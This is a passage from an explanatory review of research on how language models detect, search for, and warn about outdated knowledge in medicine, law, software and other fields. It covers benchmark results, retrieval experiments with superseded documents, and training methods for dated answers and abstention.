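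Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite problem. The researchers defined the end of its knowledge as the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between guessing and its 2015 to 2020 level. That was the second quarter of 2021, but the model still claimed to know a substantial share of facts from as late as the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. With a different threshold, Llama's gap was six to seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six. Two smaller Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but got only 36% to 37% right.

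Adding a date to the prompt changed how often the models claimed prior knowledge, but not what they knew. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" and asked for a prediction of the following month's figure, GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only went from 76% to 75%. Llama 3.3's claims fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek's claims rose instead, from 37% to 46%.

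FinDendro tests whether a model knows what it has learned, but a staleness warning also requires the model to recognize whether that information is still current. The inflation figure first published for June 2023 will never change, so a model that knows it can safely say so. A model can also honestly say that it knows the 2021 guideline on rectal cancer, but a patient in 2026 needs to know whether the recommendation has changed since then.

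### From an internal signal to a spoken warning

Models often express doubt in response to how a question is worded. In Kazei's test of 784 questions, the small Qwen model refused 147 times, always on questions about events after its cutoff. It got two-thirds of the obscure older questions wrong without refusing any of them. Nearly all the later questions named a year, which probably triggered the refusals. This may help explain why refusals in the German legal test and "I don't know" answers in the medical one were such poor guides to what had changed. A patient's question about the best treatment for a disease usually doesn't mention a year that could trigger a refusal.

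Model families also differ in how often they say an answer is on the tip of their tongue. *Knowing Without Naming* compared these reports across 14 models. The counts ranged from 4 for Gemma 3 27B to 1,468 for Mistral 7B, although a behavioural measure of the same condition ranged only from 132 to 521. Percentages are no more reliable in small models, since those with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). Even a well-calibrated percentage may not cover staleness. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), for example, excludes claims whose truth changes over time.

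Tayebi Arasteh's medical probes picked the correct evidence grade, out of four, for 47% of claims. When he asked the models for the grade directly, their median accuracy was 22%, slightly below chance. Information about the grade was available in the hidden states and in the wording of the claims, but the models' answers did not reflect it.

A developer who can read a model's hidden states can use a drift score to start a search. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) points out that most businesses that build on someone else's model can't read them, because the interface returns only text. The paper describes training models to state the confidence that a probe finds in their hidden states. That confidence is about whether an answer is correct, so models would need separate training to state a drift score.

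A drift score also gives readers too little information. It is a single number, and Elbadry's team obtained it from short answers that each named one person or organisation. If two of the ten recommendations on a page of medical advice have expired, one score for the page won't identify which two. Even for a single claim, the score doesn't show when the fact changed, what replaced it or where to look. For the governor of Pennsylvania, a high score could prompt the software to add a warning, but the software would have to get the useful part from elsewhere: "Tom Wolf was governor as of September 2022, so check the state's website for who holds the office now."

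## Looking up the current position, and judging whether a source still applies

A model can check who governs Pennsylvania with one visit to an official website, but checking whether a 2021 guideline still holds is harder. The model has to decide to search, pick the right document from a ranked list, work out whether that document still applies, and give the reader its date. A mistake at any step can produce an outdated answer with a citation attached.

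### Deciding to search

Most chatbots with a search tool decide when to use it, and some search far more often than others. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Developers' instructions account for part of the difference. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, still far more than GPT-5.3-chat's 140.

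In conversations that ChatGPT users donated to the study, questions about health led to fewer searches than questions about travel, perhaps because health questions rarely mention time.

Words about time affect whether a model searches. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked five models 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 general questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. But 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", and only one general question did. On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching when the model lacks the answer, the two models scored about 0.84 on questions with such a cue and less than 0.6 on those without one. The test omits the most important case for expert advice, in which the model knows an answer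 that may have been replaced. In that case, a probe of the model's hidden states could trigger a search without any cue in the wording.

A search query may also need a date. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) found that legal search agents favoured the period around their training cutoff. One agent, trained on dated legal questions and rewarded for good final answers, put an explicit time in 502 of its queries without being told how to write them. The other agents did so in 97 to 227 of theirs.

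### Opening the page

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) told GPT-5.6 Luna the date was August 8, 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search and opened none of the 18 results. It answered yes, citing PayPal's own website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

The researchers tested 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs, including 62 from American drug labels. When Luna searched with its usual tool, it opened no page in 53.6% of cases and relied on the short extracts in the search results. The researchers then gave Luna and six open model configurations the same ten results for each fact. Answers were stale 6.4% of the time when a model opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened.

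Models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than for others, so that comparison doesn't prove that reading prevents errors. A second test is better evidence. Google's gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the relevant page itself, and none when the researchers put the same page in its prompt.

When models gave a stale answer to an open question and cited a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases. A reader who followed the link would usually have found the current fact.

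A page that an AI model opens may be an old copy. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, changed pages on their own websites and asked AI search tools about them again. OpenAI's tool could give the new text after about 30 minutes, but those from Anthropic and xAI kept giving the old text for a day or more. For about 90 public homepages that change often, 7% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than a week old. None of the services showed users how old the copy was. A day's delay hardly matters for a guideline revised every five years, but it could hide a new security advisory when a programmer most needs it.

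### Ranking by date

Search engines rank pages mainly by how well they match the question, and an outdated page usually matches as well as its replacement. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *HoH*, using a benchmark built from monthly copies of Wikipedia. They used software to find facts that had changed between copies, and language models to write 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. Their search engine held both versions of the pages.

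When results were ranked by relevance alone, the top five included a current document for 87% of the questions and an outdated one for 88%. Giving newer pages more weight reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%. Age is a crude filter because many old pages are still correct.

Models that re-rank search results also favour passages with recent dates, even false ones. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), Fang, Tao and colleagues asked seven models to rank 100 passages by relevance. They then added invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and asked for a new ranking. The average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model, and one passage moved 95 places.

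Relevance still mattered more than date, since ranking by date alone would have moved the dates of the top ten passages forward by 90 years. But when two passages were equally relevant, giving the preferred one an old date and the other a new date reversed up to a quarter of the models' choices. Publishers could easily exploit this, since they can reset a page's date by fixing a typo. These are older models, though, and newer ones may respond differently.

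*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that a search result may carry its original publication date although someone has since changed the text, so even an accurate date can mislead. Questions about the past may require an older version, but *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that search tools return the latest version of a Wikipedia page even when the request specifies an earlier date. Filtering by page date would therefore not reliably find the law as it stood in 2019, unlike searching the date-filtered statute collections in the German legal test.

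AI search tools already cite newer pages than ordinary search does. For questions about cars, *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that pages cited by AI tools had a median age of 148 to 217 days, compared with 493 days for Google's results. Newer pages probably help someone choosing a car, but in medicine the newest page may be a blog post that repeats advice from a guideline that the medical society that issued it has since replaced.

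### When current and outdated text arrive together

Search results often include both current and outdated information, so the model has to choose between them. Ouyang and colleagues gave three models one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages, then added an outdated one. The prompt included today's date and the date of each passage, and told the model to prefer the most recent information. These are the percentages of right and wrong answers; in the remaining cases the model expressed uncertainty.

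| Model | Right, current passage | Right, outdated passage added | Wrong, current passage | Wrong, outdated passage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 81 | 4 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89 | 69 | 5 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77 | 54 | 4 | 20 |

Changing the order of the passages had opposite effects on different models. Llama 3.1 70B got 88% right when the newest passage came first and 74% when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B got 41% right with the newest passage first and 62% with it last. A developer would therefore have to test the order on each model.

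Recent models seem to handle ordinary outdated text better. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini scored 70.8% with only the correct documents and 64.6% when outdated documents were included as distractors. Its score fell to between 34% and 43% with documents designed to mislead. This benchmark and HoH use different questions, so comparing them gives only rough evidence of improvement.

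### One outdated document

The worst case is a search that finds only the old advice. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested whether an outdated document can make a model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 reversals from official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One reversal ended the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack for patients whose hearts still pump normally. Another, *Loper Bright*, ended judicial deference.

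Each model first answered without any document. If it answered correctly, the researchers asked again with the superseded advice in the prompt. They counted the new answer as "poisoned" if it no longer clearly matched the current advice. This excludes cases in which the model was already wrong, so any harm comes from the document.

With only a neutral heading giving the document's year, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5 7B lost 37%. When the prompt also told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the losses rose to 66% and 75%. Developers often write instructions like this to stop models from ignoring search results. These are the percentages of correct answers lost with such an instruction:

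| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76 | 62 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85 | 61 | 25 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 20 | 29 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 35 | 17 | 41 |

Outdated documents also misled more capable models. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own in every field, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers and 12 of its 46 correct legal answers. The paper doesn't state which instruction GPT-5.5 received, so its result can't be compared directly with the 30% and 37%.

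Each "document" in this study was just a heading with a year and a sentence giving the recommended approach, which the researchers had drawn from an official source. A real guideline would include more clues to its age, such as the trials it cites and perhaps a notice that a newer edition exists. Results with real guidelines could therefore be better.

Models' tendency to follow documents also makes retrieval useful. When the researchers supplied the current advice instead, six open models corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers they had not got right without it. A model that rejected every document that contradicted its memory would avoid outdated advice but also miss updates, so it needs some way to tell the two apart.

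### The same document on a different day

Ahmed and colleagues next tested whether dates are enough to do that. For 50 of the reversals, official sources clearly identify when the old advice stopped applying. They gave four models the same old document twice, with the same question, instructions and two possible answers. Only today's date changed, falling once while the advice was valid and once after the advice had been replaced.

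They scored each model by how often it chose the old answer while it was right, minus how often it chose it afterwards. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. They then repeated the test with the date on which the advice stopped applying, stated either in a sentence or in a small table:

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
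|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The German tenancy rule helps explain the difference. Suppose a leaflet from 2023 tells tenants to object to a termination by signed letter. That advice is right for an objection in December 2024 but wrong for one in February 2025. Both dates are after 2023, so the model can't tell from the leaflet's date which objection needs a letter. It would have to remember when the law changed, and models rarely managed that in the medical tests. If the leaflet stated that the rule applied until December 31, 2024, the model would only have to compare two dates.

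Other experiments in the study support this explanation. When the researchers copied the two large models' internal activity for the earlier date into the prompt with the later date, the models preferred the old answer. Some of the components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers. The models could evidently do the comparison once they had the right date, but the researchers supplied that date, so the test doesn't show that a model could have found it by searching.

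Recognising that advice is outdated may not be enough either. When asked in a separate prompt, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, though it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the document, it still failed to give the current answer to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without the document. Models in the clinical tests also recognised revisions without fully applying them. Software that runs such a check should act on the result by removing the document or stating in the next prompt when the document expired.

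### A modest gain from re-ranking

The researchers also tried to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. For each question, their collection held one current and two outdated documents. Their re-ranking formula weighted a document's relevance and recency equally and added a small bonus for wording about replacing earlier advice.

With accurate dates, this reduced the share of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points across four comparisons, which tested Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. The largest drop was from 64% to 54%, and 53% to 61% of answers were still poisoned. Without dates, the effect ranged from a reduction of four points to an increase of about one. With incorrect dates, the formula never selected the current document, so it did worse than ranking by relevance alone.

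### Asking a second model to check

A developer can also ask another model, known as a judge, to check whether the documents an answer cites are still in force. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, from November 2026, tests four judges on Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define many internet standards. The publisher's index records which RFC replaced which, so the researchers had a reliable answer key.

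Researchers wrote 48 answers that each cited a replaced RFC. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents, but not the sentences announcing the replacement. When the researchers added the correct line from the index, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the errors, and a simple database lookup would have caught all 48.

Real records have gaps, so the researchers deleted half of the replacements from the index. The damaged index then listed 24 replaced RFCs as in force. These are the errors that each judge caught among those 24:

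| Judge | Documents only | Index: "in force" | Index: "no replacement recorded" | Index labelled an unverified note | Index with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete index than with no index. They usually approved the outdated citation without comment, although the documents in front of them pointed to a replacement. "No replacement recorded" was true, but the judges mostly treated it as proof that the RFC was current.

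Warning the judges about gaps in the index helped three of them, but it also led to false alarms. The researchers had included 48 answers, each citing an RFC that a newer one had updated but not replaced, so the citation was still valid. GPT-5.5 and Gemini wrongly flagged none of these when the index was presented as authoritative. With the warning, they wrongly flagged eight and six respectively, the same numbers as with no index.

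The judges also seem to have relied on how similar two documents looked. Without the index, every valid citation they wrongly flagged had a newer RFC with a nearly identical title. When a replacement had a different title, Gemma caught only two of 15 errors and Claude caught seven. That could be a problem in medicine, where a society may merge an old guideline into a broader one with a new name. The test also covers only whole documents, while a living guideline can change one recommendation and keep the rest.

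### What publishers could supply

The stale-document experiment suggests that the most useful thing a publisher can add to an old page is the date its advice stopped applying. Many pages give only a publication date. A short notice at the top could give the validity period and link to the replacement: "This recommendation applied from March 2021 to May 2025. See the 2025 edition." The notice belongs on the old page because a search may find that page. In a living guideline, each recommendation needs its own dates.

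The RFC index is a good model for linking documents. It links each replaced document to its replacement and back, and records partial updates separately. Law needs more detail, because a rule can govern events from before it took effect. LegalRuleML, a format for encoding legal rules, therefore has separate fields for when a rule is in force, when it has effect and when it applies. Germany's text-form rule for commercial leases took effect in January 2025 but did not apply to a lease from 2023 until January 2026.

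Machine-readable dates help only if the search tool reads them. Many websites put such data in a hidden block of code called JSON-LD. Chen and colleagues placed test codes in these blocks. The tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI missed all of them but read similar codes in visible text. xAI's tool also didn't read past the first half megabyte of a page. For now, publishers should put validity dates in ordinary text near the top, as well as in any structured data. A date beside the recommendation might also appear in the search extract, which would help a model that doesn't open the page.

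A search tool may also be unable to open an official page, and may then have to rely on an old copy or someone else's summary. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive the official pages for their 87 medical reversals automatically, 48 blocked the request or were unavailable.

### When a search finds nothing newer

A failed search for a newer edition is evidence that none exists, but its strength depends on how good the search was. The guideline in the earlier example had a 26% chance of having a newer edition. Suppose the search would find a new edition 80% of the time if there was one. The chance that it exists but the search missed it is 0.26 × 0.2, or 5.2%, and the chance that none exists is 74%. After an empty search, the chance of a newer edition is therefore:

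5.2 ÷ (5.2 + 74) ≈ 7%

If the search would find a new edition only 30% of the time, the same calculation gives about 20%, and the user learns very little from an empty search. Checking the publisher's own list of guidelines is closer to the 80% case, and glancing at five search extracts is closer to the 30% case. Both rates are illustrative, but a developer could estimate the real ones by searching for guidelines known to have been replaced.

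Models don't reliably make this distinction. In HoH, they often expressed uncertainty when they found nothing relevant, but gave confident wrong answers when they found only an outdated passage. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that searching made models worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. They did much better when the results included text indicating that there was no answer. A publisher could similarly state on a guideline's page that it reviewed the advice in October 2026 and left it unchanged. That would be much better evidence that the advice still applies than an old page with no notice.

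When a search finds no newer version of a document, the answer should therefore give the document's date and say where and when the model looked. For example, the model could write, "This advice is from the society's 2021 guideline. I checked its guideline list on December 5, 2026 and found no later edition." This is more accurate than "This is the current guideline," which claims too much. If the publisher has confirmed that the advice still applies, the answer should also give the date of that confirmation.

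When a page fails to load, the model might find an older copy elsewhere and present it as the latest version. It should instead tell the reader what it couldn't check: "This is the 2021 advice. I couldn't open the society's guideline list, so look there for a newer edition before relying on it." The reader may be able to open the page even if the model can't. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's tool kept reporting a repaired page as broken for up to 11 hours, without trying it again.

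## Training models to hedge by date

A model that can't open a society's guideline list has to rely on what it learned in training. Ideally, it would give the date of that knowledge without being asked. Developers can train habits like this, but no study published in 2026 appears to train models to warn that their knowledge may be out of date. Several train related skills, such as linking facts to years, preferring current advice, declining to answer or checking whether an answer fits a given date.

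### Text marked with its date

Ordinary pretraining doesn't give a model the dates when its training texts were written. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) added the year of publication to the start of each passage, as in "year: 2014". They used these passages, taken from news articles from 2010 to 2018, to further train Google's T5 model, hiding names and dates for it to fill in. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same articles without the years, and nine more on one year of articles each.

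"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" compared a model trained on text labelled with its year to one trained without the labels. Both had to complete statements such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", where the right answer is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. For the years 2010 to 2018, the dated model scored 29.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answers, and the undated model scored 28.1. The undated model often gave a more prominent name from the wrong year. When asked for the head of the British government in 2011, it named Theresa May, while the dated model correctly named David Cameron.

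The effect on confidence matters more for warning users about outdated answers. The researchers took statements that a model had completed correctly for 2018, changed the year in the prompt to each year from 2019 to 2029, and tracked the probability of the 2018 answer. In the model trained on text labeled with dates, that probability fell faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had not. Nobody had told the model how often facts change, so it had evidently learned from the labeled text that some kinds of facts go out of date sooner.

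A second test used 86 handwritten statements about the future. The dated model became less sure each year about changeable facts, such as the host city of basketball's All-Star Game. Its uncertainty about facts that rarely or never change stayed nearly flat until 2022, then began to rise too, even for fixed facts such as the location of a landmark. The model trained without years also ranked the three kinds of fact in the right order, so the dates improved an ability that was present without them.

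The researchers did not train the model to tell readers about these changes in probability, and its uncertainty grows only when the prompt includes the current year. Publication dates are also only a rough guide to when a fact was true. An article from 2018 can describe a rule from 2011, and fewer than 4% of the sentences in the news collection mentioned a year from the training period.

Two later projects separate knowledge by period. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains 12 small models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. *TiMoE* (2025) trains separate components on text from different periods and uses only those whose text is no later than the date of the question. Both keep later knowledge out of an answer about the past, but a model with a strict 2019 cutoff can still give 2019 advice in 2026 without a warning.

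Dhingra and colleagues also found that training on text marked with its date let them update a model in fewer steps. After 10,000 more steps on a mixture of new and old articles, their model matched one retrained for 300,000 steps. Newer work suggests that updating does less damage than developers have feared. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models on web pages collected after the models' cutoffs. Five improved on questions about later news, and average scores on 13 general tests moved by no more than 0.01.

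Those averages combine many gains and losses. On true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, the larger OLMo 2 model corrected 25.3% of its answers but got 13.1% wrong that it had previously got right. Some of these changes are probably due to guessing. In the new collections, 60% to 70% of the web addresses had appeared in earlier ones, so an update can repeat old advice along with the new.

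### Answering as of a chosen year

A model may have learned the current answer and still give an older one. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 70B, whose training text ends in September 2022, scored 17.2 out of 100 against the answers for 2022. It scored 55.9 when the researchers compared each answer with whichever year matched it best. Much of the difference probably comes from answers that were once right, although having many past answers also makes a question easier to match by chance.

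The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions paired with their 2022 answers, without mentioning a year in the prompts. They chose questions that the model could already answer correctly in at least some of ten attempts, because they wanted to change which answer it preferred rather than teach it new facts. The score against the 2022 answers rose to 27.9. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the prompt, with five examples, gave a score of 27.4, so a developer could get most of the benefit without training.

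Fine-tuning a model to one year also improves its answers for the year before, but not as much as tuning it to that earlier year. The original model scored 19.8 against the 2021 answers, the version tuned to 2022 scored 23.7, and a version tuned to 2021 scored 29.2. A model tuned to the newest year would therefore not be the best choice for the tenant whose objection dates from before a change in the law. Fine-tuning can evidently change which facts a model gives, but when van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years in a model's training examples, the year implied by its verb tenses mostly did not move.

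A third version comes closest to training a model to give an as-of date. For each training question, the researchers started at 2022 and worked backwards until they found a year whose answer the model could produce. They then trained it to begin with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year ..., the answer is:" and fill in that year. A reader would see a separate date for each claim instead of one cutoff for all of them. This version scored 25.7 against the 2022 answers, slightly below the version tuned to that year, but had the highest score, 57.9, against the best-matching year.

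The main results score only the answers, not the years in front of them, so they don't show whether a reader could trust the dates, and other evidence suggests caution. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models on questions such as who currently holds a role. Scores on its Wikipedia questions fell by an average of 21.7% when the model also had to give the right dates. A wrong as-of date could be worse than none, because a reader who sees "2022" beside a fact from 2019 may decide not to check it.

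### Contrasting current advice with the model's own

To update its medical knowledge, a model must replace one plausible recommendation with another. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Huang, Quan and colleagues described training that presents the two side by side. They took recommendations from current American cancer guidelines and asked Qwen3 4B whether each was correct. When the model rejected one, they asked what it would recommend instead and how the two differed. The training material then contrasted the current advice with the model's alternative.

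That alternative could be an old edition of the guideline, advice from 2019, another country's practice or something the model made up. The method therefore corrects errors in general but doesn't label any of them with the date the advice changed.

The researchers presented the same updates in four formats, based on 2,530 patient cases. Three formats dealt with one patient at a time. In the fourth, extended matching, several patients shared a list of possible answers, so the model had to work out which recommendation fitted which patient. They tested the results on 1,992 real cancer cases in which the model had to determine the stage of the disease:

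| Training | All cases | Rules that changed often | Rules that changed less | Old rule would give a different stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 54.5 | 62.6 | 56.0 |
| Extended matching | 64.8 | 62.4 | 68.9 | 62.0 |
| Multiple selection | 61.7 | 60.9 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
| Short answer | 62.7 | 60.1 | 67.3 | 56.0 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 54.0 |

The last column is the most relevant to stale advice, but it covers only 2.5% of the cases, or about 50. The rise from 56% to 62% therefore amounts to about three patients.

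An older test, MedGUIDE, provides indirect evidence that the training displaced outdated advice. The answers to 92.2% of its liver cancer questions still agree with the current guideline, and the model's score on that set rose from 63.1% to 82.1% after extended matching. Only 43.8% of the lung cancer answers still agree, and the model's score on that set fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. A model that has learned newer advice should score lower against an outdated answer key, but new mistakes would also lower its score, and these results don't distinguish between the two causes.

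The study did not test whether the model could recognise when a user proposed outdated advice, or warn that its own advice might be old. The earlier preference tuning on conflicting HIV and diabetes advice trained models to reject the wrong version, but only for recommendations they had memorised. A model that has learned this year's guideline perfectly can still repeat it just as confidently after the next edition appears.

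### Rewarding "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a question, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used this method to teach a model when to abstain on questions about particular periods. The model reads a long document and answers a question such as who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but the correct response was "No Answer".

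During reinforcement learning, an exactly correct answer earns 2 points and a partly correct one earns less. "No Answer" earns 1 point if the question has no answer. A wrong answer or an unnecessary "No Answer" earns nothing. Before this stage, the researchers trained the model on worked solutions from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning failed without this step.

The trained version of Qwen2.5 1.5B got 43.4% of the easier questions exactly right, compared with 40.0% for GPT-4o. On the harder questions, it got 35.8% right and GPT-4o got 30.0%. Beating a much larger model is impressive, but OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than both, and neither OpenAI model was trained on this test.

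The gain did not carry over to abstention on a general reading test, because the training had mostly taught the model to answer. The test included 1,531 questions that had no answer in the text. The untrained model correctly abstained on 1,266 of them, though it also abstained on 1,047 questions that did have an answer. The model correctly abstained on 11 after reinforcement learning on the easier questions about time, and on 1 after training on the harder questions about time.

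The share of unanswerable questions in the training set also had a large effect. When 12.4% of the questions had no answer, the model rarely abstained. When the researchers raised the share to 50%, it always abstained. The scoring rule may explain both results. Ignoring partial credit, answering every question in the first set scores higher than always abstaining as long as the model gets at least 7% of the answerable questions right. In the second set, it needs to get half of them right, and a small model early in training may find it easier to earn points by abstaining.

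In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to vary the reward for abstaining from question to question. They started from an existing rule that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when p is above 50%.

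TIAR estimates p by sampling eight responses to the same question. Suppose one is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The model was right in one of its six attempts, so p is about 0.17. TIAR then adds 1 − 2p, or about 0.67, to the training signal for the two abstentions. If five attempts had been right and one wrong, it would subtract 0.67 instead. TIAR makes this adjustment after the usual step of comparing the eight rewards with their average, because changing the reward itself also weakened the signal for right answers.

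The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on AbstentionBench, a collection of tests covering six reasons to abstain. TIAR had the best or joint-best score in five of the six categories for at least one of the models. The exception was stale information, where TIAR scored 74.5 to the simpler rule's 74.7 on Llama, and 80.4 to 81.1 on Qwen. TIAR beat the simpler rule on 17 of the 31 tests overall, which is little better than chance, and each result came from a single training run.

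It makes sense that staleness was the exception. TIAR rewards abstention when a model's attempts are mostly wrong, which is a good sign that an answer is missing. With a stale claim, the model has an answer that was once right and may give it in all eight attempts. If the answer key is as old as the claim, those attempts all count as right and TIAR trains the model not to abstain.

A current answer key would reverse that signal, but the model would learn to say "I don't know" about advice it knows well. The patient asking about watch-and-wait would not find out that the 2021 guideline reserved it for trials and selected cases. The best response would give the old advice with its date, but these scoring rules have no category for that. A grader would have to count "the 2021 guideline did not formally recommend it, so look for a newer edition" as right, wrong or an abstention.

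### Checking an answer against a date

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to training a date-aware warning, but it aims to make models ignore events they know about from after a given date, rather than warn about events they may have missed. For example, a model asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 should not mention Elon Musk's purchase of the company. This is useful for testing investment strategies on past data.

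They argued that training a model to copy good answers is not enough, because the same answer can be acceptable for one date and not for another. Their method gives the model a question, a date and a possible answer. The model learns to write a critique that identifies anything too recent for that date, followed by a verdict. GPT-5.4 wrote the example critiques. Each question about an event appeared with dates 1, 14 and 30 days before the event, in several wordings.

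Before training, Qwen2.5 7B revealed the later outcome in 76.75% of its answers to such questions. Training on good answers reduced this to 35.5%, and training on critiques reduced it to 0.75%. The last figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because any answer other than the true outcome counts as a success, even a wrong one. In longer descriptions, the share of claims that were too recent fell from 21.8% to 14.0% after training, and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.2%. A critique that checked only whether the claims were true did not reduce the share of too-recent claims.

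The same format could work for staleness, with the model judging whether a claim from 2021 is safe to state without a warning in 2026. But this task is harder. Ding and colleagues trained models to withhold facts they had learned, while a staleness warning concerns changes a model hasn't learned about. If a guideline had changed since training, the critique could not cite the new one, so it would have to be based on the age of the advice and how often such advice changes.

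### What the training data would need

Each training example for a staleness warning would need a claim with its date, a record of what later happened to it, and a simulated present date in the prompt. These illustrations are for a model whose training text ends in December 2022:

| Claim the model learned | Simulated present | Status on that date | Response to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish doctors do not formally recommend watch-and-wait (2021 guideline) | March 2023 | Still holds | Give the advice and the guideline's year |
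| The same claim | December 2026 | Replaced in 2025 | Give it as the 2021 advice and tell the reader to look for a newer edition |
| John Legend sang with Mika Newton at the 2022 Grammys | December 2026 | Still holds | State it without a warning |

The first two rows train the model to give a stronger warning as the same claim ages. Ahmed and colleagues tested models with pairs like this by showing them one old document on two dates. The third row stops the model from learning to warn about everything after a long gap. The set should also include old recommendations that later editions kept, because otherwise the model could learn that all medical advice expires.

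The change has to come after the model's cutoff. If the model has already learned the 2025 guideline, the second row trains it to withhold what it learned. As with the drift probes, this requirement leaves few examples for a new model. Researchers could develop the method on models with old cutoffs, such as those in *DatedGPT*. The 2013 version predates more than a decade of recorded changes. However, these models have only 1.3 billion parameters, and a method that works on them might not work on a large model.

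Dated facts are plentiful. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) introduced ChronosAlign, a dataset of about 26,000 questions with answers for different years between 2010 and 2025. Pletenev and colleagues released their labelled questions, which include many whose answers don't change. But most of this material comes from Wikipedia, Wikidata or ordinary chat. The medical sets built from guideline histories contain hundreds or a few thousand revisions, and they leave out the advice that stayed the same.

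The simulated date also has to affect the answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) asked models about places in Vietnam after a 2025 reform merged many provinces. In one set-up, the prompt gave a date after the reform and extended reasoning was switched off. Nine of 12 models still named only the old province in 41% to 99% of their answers. Access to the date through a tool did not help either. Five of six models never used the tool, and the sixth, GPT-6 Luna, used it for 29% of the questions but still answered with the old province every time.

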